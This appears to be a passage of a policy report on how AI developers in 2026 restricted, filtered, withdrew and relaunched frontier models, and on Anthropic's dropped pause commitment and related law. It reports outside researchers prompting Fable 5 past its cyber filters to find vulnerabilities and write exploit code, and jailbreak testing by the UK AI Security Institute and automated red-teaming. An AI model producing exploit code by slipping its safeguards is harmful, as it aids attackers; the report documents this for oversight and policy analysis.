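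OpenAI combined vetting with general release from the start. It released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to paying customers in February 2026. This was the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could carry out complete attacks. OpenAI redirected risky-looking requests to an older model, and security professionals who needed the full ability could verify their identity through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. This approach lets ordinary customers use the model without waiting, but it requires filters to be ready at release, and Anthropic did not yet trust its own filters to contain Mythos.

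### Releasing with temporary measures

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public one week after writing that nobody had the safeguards the model needed. At launch, it described the filters as robust enough for general release but stricter than ideal. The two statements are hard to reconcile fully, but Anthropic had aimed for safeguards that were both strong and precise, and it claimed only to have achieved strength. It accepted less precise filters so that people could use the model's other abilities sooner.

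The main temporary measure was a fallback. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. The same happens with suspected distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing one. Switching to a weaker model for risky subjects was among the stopgaps in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, although the current policy did not require it here. In early data, the fallback affected fewer than 5% of sessions. Biologists would encounter it far more often than novelists, who might never notice the filters.

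Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, so that staff could look for attacks spread over many requests. It promised to log every time a person looked at the data and not to train on it. The company has said that this policy hurts it somewhat with customers, some of whom had agreements under which it stored nothing. By November it was planning a version of the monitoring that runs on data in customers' own systems.

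The filters looked strong in two tests. With them on, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of hacking tasks, though nobody in that test was trying to evade them. An outside partner sent it single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and it complied with none. But in a brief test, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak.

Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that Anthropic had gone from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version in less than three months. The gap was 63 days (2.1 months) from the limited release and 105 days (about three and a half months) from the first wide internal use. Neither figure measures how long it takes to build cyber safeguards from scratch, because Fable's filters extended the ones Anthropic already ran.

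### Removing or blocking the ability

Fable's filters block a dangerous ability that the model still has. Vetted customers got the same model, under the name Claude Mythos 5, with the cyber filters lifted, and Anthropic planned a separate programme for biologists that would lift the biology filters and leave the cyber ones on. A developer that blocks an ability can therefore make exemptions by subject, with little effect on the model's usefulness to everyone else. On one set of scientific research tasks in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the latest restricted model scored 75.3% and its public version 74.6%, a difference the company attributes to the filters.

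A thief who copied the weights would get the ability without the filters. To protect against theft as well, a developer would have to remove the ability itself, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. But some abilities come from general skill. Anthropic's Mythos-class models beat specialised protein software at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a harmless virus's shell, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them to do this. Such predictions are a step in designing gene therapies, but they could also help someone design dangerous viruses. Removing the ability is even harder in cybersecurity, because a model that can repair a flaw in code has much of the knowledge an attacker needs.

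The ability also spreads to cheaper models. In September 2026, Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners. By November, its generally available Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on one of the company's hacking tests with the safeguards off, against 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. On rediscovering known software flaws, Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% and Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3%. Restricting one top model therefore protects for only a few months unless the developer extends the filters and vetting to the models beneath it. Anthropic has done so, and security teams must now also apply to use the advanced cyber abilities of Opus 5.5 and the smaller Sonnet 5.5.

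### Withdrawing a released model

On June 12, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government used national security powers to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order applied wherever they were and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone and left its other models running.

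The government's letter did not explain the concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way past the filters, and it later identified the source as the Amazon researchers' report. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 in a particular way that got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

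The two sides disagreed about how much that mattered. Anthropic argued that the Amazon technique had only got through the filters' margin of safety, meaning the probably harmless requests they block as a precaution. It gave the same exploitation task to eight weaker models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and all eight could do it. If that is right, the withdrawal prevented little misuse, because attackers could have used the other models throughout. But a government that has just seen testers get past the filters within days of launch cannot quickly tell whether the next technique will stay inside the margin. Officials did not publish their analysis, so outsiders know their reasoning mainly from Anthropic, the company they were acting against.

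Two things changed before access resumed. Anthropic added the new classifier, and it made commitments to the government:

- For models that advance abilities relevant to national security, officials will get early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic's engineers to help test them.
- The company will promptly tell the government about serious jailbreaks and share the fixes for independent testing.
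- Anthropic will provide staff and computing power for joint research.

The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to the commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change. Some American organisations had already received approval to use Mythos 5 again on June 26, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after the order. Anthropic reported that the department's own AI testing centre had examined both the old and the new filters and found them extraordinarily strong, which makes it harder to tell how much the new classifier contributed to the decision.

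Withdrawing a model stops further misuse, but users keep what they have already learned from it. Someone who had used Fable 5 to find an unknown flaw on June 10 would still have known about it on June 13. The withdrawal was also much more disruptive than a delay before launch would have been, because customers had begun to rely on the model, and the partners using Mythos 5 for defence lost it as well. Anthropic objected that if every developer had to recall a product over a narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would halt. It said it supports a power to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law, with clear technical grounds.

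### A limited release at the government's request

Less than two weeks after that order, the White House's cyber and science policy offices asked OpenAI, for security reasons, to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The article called it the first such request to an American AI company. Officials were still building a framework for testing new models, work that began with an executive order of June 2.

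OpenAI began a preview of GPT-5.6 on June 26 with about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them, while OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the list. OpenAI did not consider the model over its own Critical threshold. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that the strongest version had found flaws and some building blocks of attacks in two web browsers' code but had not produced a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI added that tests cannot capture every use, and gave this uncertainty as one of its own reasons for releasing in stages.

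The safeguards were in place before the preview started. OpenAI used the same kind of refusal training and two-stage live monitoring as for ChatGPT agent. It had also run more than 700,000 hours of computing on Nvidia A100 chips to search for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI used the preview to learn whether legitimate customers could still do their work, and named no defect that it had to fix before wider release. It also objected to making such access restrictions standard, because they keep the tools from defenders.

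OpenAI then set general release for July 9, 13 days after the preview began (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). The difference from Anthropic's 63 days fits the state of each company's safeguards, since OpenAI already considered its filters adequate while Anthropic was still building its own.

| Model | First limited release | Release of a guarded version to everyone | Gap |
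|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | February 2026 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, followed by Fable 5 | April 7 | June 9 | 2.1 months |
| GPT-5.6 | June 26 | July 9 | 0.4 months |

A restricted release may also give defenders only a short time before rivals catch up. On June 2, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months. On June 26, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software flaws, using about a third as much output. This is one test from one company, so it does not refute a forecast about many companies.

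Once Anthropic had built the filters, it could release a guarded model to the public alongside an unguarded one with restricted access. It did so again in September, releasing Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported. It released version 5.2 of each the same way in November. The public has never had the unguarded version, and eight months after Project Glasswing began, people who want the full hacking ability still have to apply for it.

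### Locking down or deleting the weights

None of these restricted releases shortened the time during which the model's weights could be stolen. Only action on the weights can do that. A company can lock down the weights by moving them to a small isolated system, removing most employees' access and encrypting the copies. OpenAI tightened protection and encryption for Astra's weights in August 2026, when it was already holding the model back. A lockdown is quicker than securing a whole company, but it slows research and, like a tight limit on outgoing data, conflicts with selling the model. A developer that wants to lock down the weights properly may therefore have to hold back release as well.

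Deleting the weights removes the danger if the company finds every copy, including checkpoints saved during training, and nobody has already stolen one. No leading developer has publicly reported deleting a finished frontier model because its security was inadequate. Deletion would cost the company the money spent on the training run and cause a long delay, but the company would keep its data and methods and could train the model again once its security was ready.

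## Can a company keep a promise to wait for its safeguards?

Companies have held back dangerous models for weeks or months while they finished safeguards, but no company has waited for years. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause for as long as its safeguards took to finish. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, when it thought the promise might soon require it to stop for years.

### The promise and its exceptions

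In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures. A pause in scaling would have covered better algorithms as well as bigger training runs. Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Customers would have kept the models they already had.

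Anthropic also wrote in a footnote that, to avoid a race to the bottom, it would measure the danger from its own models against a world that had search engines and textbooks but no other company's advanced AI, so it would not use rivals' models as an excuse. The one exception was an extreme emergency in which "a clearly bad actor", such as a rogue state, was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and in which AI could help prevent it. Even then, the company would consult governments and explain itself publicly as far as possible.

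Anthropic drew attention to its promise to pause training. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, it said it was "unilaterally adopting" its own and called the pause perhaps the most notable part. In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic presented the pause as an incentive to solve the safety problems, because doing so would let it resume training.

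*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic widened the exception in the second version of its policy, from October 2024. By May 2025 the wider exception was in a footnote on page 13. Under it, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, since Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and work hard to persuade the US government to regulate. In the summary at the front of the document, Anthropic described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and did not mention the exception.

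### What changed in February 2026

Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections but no longer promised to pause if stronger ones were late. Protection against theft by state hackers, which the old policy required at the next thresholds, became a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic said that its tests could not settle whether a model was dangerous, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that it could hardly meet the higher requirements alone. It could have defined those requirements loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

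In an appendix to the current version, Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is when every competitor with such a model can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risks, in which case Anthropic will at least match them. "Highly capable" refers to the threshold for automated AI research, so neither promise covers a model that is dangerous only because of biology or hacking. Both promises also depend on detailed knowledge of rivals' unreleased models, which Anthropic concedes it will often lack.

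Anthropic added a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap lists public goals with target dates, but Anthropic says the goals are not hard commitments. The reports assess how dangerous its models are, including some that only its staff can use, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk model largely because rivals' models are just as dangerous, the report must compare the models, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve it. Outside review is mandatory only when a model is highly capable and Anthropic has cut important information from the report's public version. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review at other times.

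Williams and Freund value the reports, especially for covering internal models, but object that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went further in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thought nothing in the list of thresholds and protections was likely to bind the company in any important way, and that the reports, the roadmap, and the power of executives and the board to block big advances mattered most.

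### Progress on the published goals

The roadmap's record now covers about eight months. Anthropic (2026) lists the current goals and every change to them, and *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the original wording of the goals Anthropic has finished or changed.

| Goal | Target date | Position on October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start ambitious research projects on security | April 1, 2026 | Done; two projects began |
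| Report on keeping customers' data for safety checks | April 1, 2026 | Finished March 29; no dated goal followed |
| Plan for working on isolated networks | May 15, moved to September 30, 2026 | Mostly done, without the physical security |
| Prototype for checking which weights produced an answer | September 30, 2026 | Done |
| Check training and behaviour against the company's published principles for Claude | October 1, 2026 | Retired, partly achieved |
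| Find jailbreaks better than the bounty programme does | January 1, 2027 | Done October 6 |
| Central, AI-checked records of all critical development work | January 1, 2027 | Under way |
| Investigate attacks with little or no human help | January 1, 2027 | Under way |
| Improve security across the whole company | July 1, 2027 | Under way |

The jailbreak goal shows that a company can meet a deadline even when the penalty for missing it isn't a pause. Anthropic compared its automated system with the best human submissions on eight biology questions across three generations of filters. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took one to two days, while the bounty programmes had run for weeks or months.

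Anthropic made less progress on defences against the strongest attackers. It delayed the plan for isolated networks by four and a half months so that staff could work on ordinary security first. In May it doubted that such networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run finished models in isolated environments soon. However, it had put little work into the physical protections those environments would need.

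Anthropic considers it plausible that its models could automate the work of large research teams, which is roughly its threshold for automated AI research, as soon as early 2027. Its company-wide security goal is not due until July 2027, and it has not promised that meeting the goal will bring it to SL4, the level it recommends for the industry at that threshold.

### The case for dropping the pause

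Karnofsky, who had pushed for the change since February 2025, and Anthropic make an argument with three steps:

1. Anthropic could not build safeguards against state hackers before its models needed them.
2. If it paused alone until they were ready, less careful companies would take the lead.
3. The threat of a pause put pressure on staff to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold.

The claim that the safeguards were out of reach is well supported for SL5, and Anthropic cited RAND's judgement of that level when it explained the change. But the security it moved into its recommendations is roughly SL4, and RAND did not estimate how long SL4 would take to build. SL5 was still relevant, because Anthropic's old policy said that automated AI research might need something stronger than the company's next security level. However, it is a poor guide to how soon Anthropic could have met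 the lower standard.

Even if Anthropic is right about how long safeguards take to build, it had promised to pause if they were late. The case for the change therefore depends mostly on what would happen if Anthropic paused alone.

Karnofsky thinks that if Anthropic paused, some companies not far behind it would treat the pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He expects that Anthropic would look alarmist, because it could not prove that its models were dangerous, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire. Anthropic adds that it would lose its ability to do safety research and that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

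The evidence suggests that a company would fall behind its rivals if it paused for years, but not if it paused for weeks or months. Anthropic expected many rivals to match Mythos within 6 to 12 months, so a two-year pause would leave it far behind. Some of those rival models might have weak safeguards, as Grok 4 apparently did at its release. But Anthropic held Mythos-class models back from the general public for 105 days and OpenAI spent 26 days finishing Astra's safeguards, and both still had leading models afterwards. Anthropic could have kept a promise to delay for a limited time, or to delay any dangerous model while it had a clear lead, instead of limiting that promise to automated AI research.

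The argument also assumes that Anthropic would remain more careful than the companies it is trying to stay ahead of. One critic pointed out that a company's actions determine whether it is cautious, so a developer that speeds up to match a reckless rival has become less cautious itself.

The main evidence of pressure to declare models safe is Karnofsky's own account. He wrote that declaring that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic with little benefit to the public, and that he felt enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities. He does not think the company made any unreasonable calls.

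The public record is consistent with Karnofsky's account but doesn't prove it. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as over the biology threshold in May 2025, when it had the safeguards that step required. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra even though its framework called for a halt at that level, so the prospect of a halt does not always keep a company quiet. But OpenAI's safeguards were only weeks from completion. Since dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic has raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models. Karnofsky would predict this because the company now has less to lose by being frank, but its models had also become more capable.

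Any rule with serious consequences, including a law, creates the same pressure. Drug companies would also rather find that their drugs are safe, so regulators examine the evidence themselves. Karnofsky favours a similar system for AI, in which developers make a case for safety to an outside authority. The pressure he describes is at least as good a reason to have someone else judge whether a model has crossed the threshold as to remove the penalty.

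### The case against

The main objection is that a promise means little if a company can rewrite it before it has to act. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In his view, a pause turned out to depend on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea, because if they did not, they would change the policy. A defender of the old policy replied that its text had stated clearly when Anthropic would pause, but that its success had always depended on governments turning such policies into law, which now seemed extremely unlikely.

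Karnofsky accepts part of the criticism. He wrote that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was committed to pausing on its own, and that the company was responsible for that impression. But he says he never expected these policies to bring about a voluntary pause. He wanted them to make companies work harder on safeguards, give regulators tested practices to copy, and build agreement about the risks. In his 2024 primer, he had already suggested letting a company out of its commitments if a developer that ignored them was close to building more capable models.

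Karnofsky's account describes his own intentions fairly, but Anthropic made a stronger commitment in 2023. The company wrote, "We commit to pause training before a model's capability level outstrips" its security, and allowed an exception only for an extreme emergency. It did not adopt anything like the exit Karnofsky describes until 2024.

He also denies that Anthropic can revise its policy at any time. The rewrite took about a year and needed the board's approval. That process is a real constraint, but nobody outside the company's own governance could have stopped the change. It was also the third time in eleven months that Anthropic had loosened a commitment, after the changes to its ASL-4 promise and its ASL-3 security standard in the spring of 2025.

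Anthropic removed the pause before any model had triggered it, and this timing can be used to defend or criticize the decision. Karnofsky argues that a change at the last possible moment would have looked much worse. He also thought that formally using the old exception would have alarmed nobody and would have taught other developers that they could drop commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. Critics can reply that Anthropic dropped the promise once it could see that keeping it would require a large sacrifice, and that a promise is supposed to hold in that situation.

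Some critics said that people had relied on the commitment, even in choosing their careers. Karnofsky was surprised by how few specific examples they gave of who had promised what to whom. Habryka's conversations are evidence of what employees said in private. The statement about the British government's plans is better evidence, because in it the company itself drew attention to the pause. Williams and Freund conclude that many people took the promise as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

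They also worry that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will copy its retreat but not its reports. Karnofsky doubts any leading company would pause alone for long because of such a policy, so he sees little harm in admitting it. He hopes rivals will feel pressure to match the quality of Anthropic's reports, but that pressure will be weak if few people read the reports closely.

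Williams and Freund at first viewed the change rather negatively but came to view it more positively. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They think the company could have paused and fallen behind, kept the promise and then used the exception, or dropped the promise and explained why. They prefer the last option. They still think Anthropic could have made more promises that do not depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain level. A company could keep promises like these even in a race, since they would set it back much less than stopping.

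Karnofsky himself wrote that "we can't leave this up to the companies", and several critics thought Anthropic should have said so much more prominently. Williams and Freund argued that if the problem is that no company can slow down alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since published a policy framework and called for new laws, so that criticism is weaker now than it was in February.

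The distrust has lasted, and on November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its main charge was that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the decision to drop the pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, but people could sign for many reasons, so the number does not show how many object to the new policy. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised Anthropic's rival xAI.

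### When rivals do not wait

Like Anthropic, OpenAI made its safeguards depend on its competitors. Its 2025 Preparedness Framework has a clause that applies if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards.

| Policy | What rivals have to do | What the company may or must do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A bad actor brings global catastrophe close | May loosen its restrictions | Consult governments; explain publicly if possible |
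| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Pass a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk; press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Build or release a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | May adjust its required safeguards | Confirm the facts; announce the change; do not meaningfully raise the overall risk; stay more protective than the rival |
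| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Fall well behind, or all show strong safety | Must delay its highly capable models until it has a strong case for their safety or matches its rivals | Clear or strong evidence about the rivals |

OpenAI's clause has stricter conditions than Anthropic's second exception, but they may not constrain OpenAI much. If the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI needs very few to be more protective. The main limit is that the overall risk must not rise meaningfully, and OpenAI judges that itself.

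Under Anthropic's older clauses and OpenAI's, a company starts from the full safeguards and may do less if a rival behaves badly. Since February, Anthropic's baseline has been what it expects to achieve alone, and it promises more only if its rivals behave well or fall behind. To avoid delay, a company under the first approach has to produce evidence that a rival is behaving badly, while under the second it can say that it does not know enough about its competitors.

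Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also says that its adoption of some protections may depend on whether other developers adopt them. So the policies of three leading developers allowed for rivals' conduct before Anthropic rewrote its policy. But developers did not always do less when a rival did. After xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with little evidence of working biology filters, Anthropic kept its own filters and OpenAI and Google introduced theirs. These three companies already had the filters or were close to having them, so this was a much easier test than waiting years for security.

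### What the law requires

A law that made every company wait could remove the fear of falling behind. The European Union comes closest to having one. Companies can voluntarily use its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have all signed the code's safety chapter.

Companies that sign the code must define levels of risk and describe the safeguards each level calls for. They must also estimate when they expect to have a model beyond the highest level they have reached so far, as a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and explain their assumptions. This is in effect a forecast of how much warning they will have. The code does not require them to estimate how long the safeguards will take to build, which is also needed to predict a lag.

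A company that signs may develop, sell or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. It must allow a safety margin for weak tests and for safeguards that fail. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, it must reduce them to an acceptable level before continuing, if necessary by restricting or withdrawing the model. This requirement resembles the promise Anthropic abandoned. In the debate over version 3.0, one critic asked Karnofsky what law could have kept the pause in place if not this one.

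The weakness is that each company writes its own test of what is acceptable. The European Commission can challenge that judgement. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) reports. But the EU AI Act exempts some research and testing before a model goes on sale, so it is unclear how far the Commission could make a company stop training.

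American states ask for less.

| Law | In force | Main duties | Does it require a company to wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Only if the company's own framework does |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | No general rule |
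| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to California's, with annual independent audits from 2028 | No general rule |

Under California's law, a large developer that breaks its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, so a promise to wait is enforceable while it remains in the framework. The company can still change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance document and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, so a promise in that policy does not automatically become a legal one.

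A $1 million fine would cost a company less than a long pause. It is little more than 1% of GPT-4's reported training cost, and newer models cost more. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audits in Illinois as the first that any state requires. The audits may make it harder for a company to misreport its progress, but they do not stop it from moving a deadline.

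In 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments removed that rule and brought the law closer to California's.

### Proposals for a mandatory wait

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). That standard would rarely have delayed a model, because Anthropic says the available tests cannot show whether a model's risk is high.

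A month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed stronger measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants the law to require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the leading companies, and to let the government block risky training. He also proposes that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

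Unlike the old promise, a fixed wait would start when a model was much stronger than the last, without anyone having to establish that it was dangerous, so a company would have less reason to argue that it had not crossed a threshold. If the law applied to every American developer, waiting would not give an American competitor the lead. But the wait would end after 90 days whether or not the safeguards were ready.

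Ninety days is enough for some safeguards. Anthropic refined Fable 5's biology filters in 59 days, but its first biology filters took at least 7 months. The wait would also push back the next threshold. In the earlier example of a badly timed test, a 90-day wait could cut the lag from 5.8 months to about 2.8 if it delayed the next model by the full three months, but the delay would probably be shorter because human researchers would keep working. The wait would barely affect a lag of years in protecting weights from state hackers, where the power to block training matters more.

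The idea has some support within the industry. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, although that does not commit them to the details of the November plan. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). An American law would not bind developers in China, so it would reduce but not end the fear of losing the lead. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of January 15, 2027, to publish further proposals for controlling the pace of development or explain why it will not.
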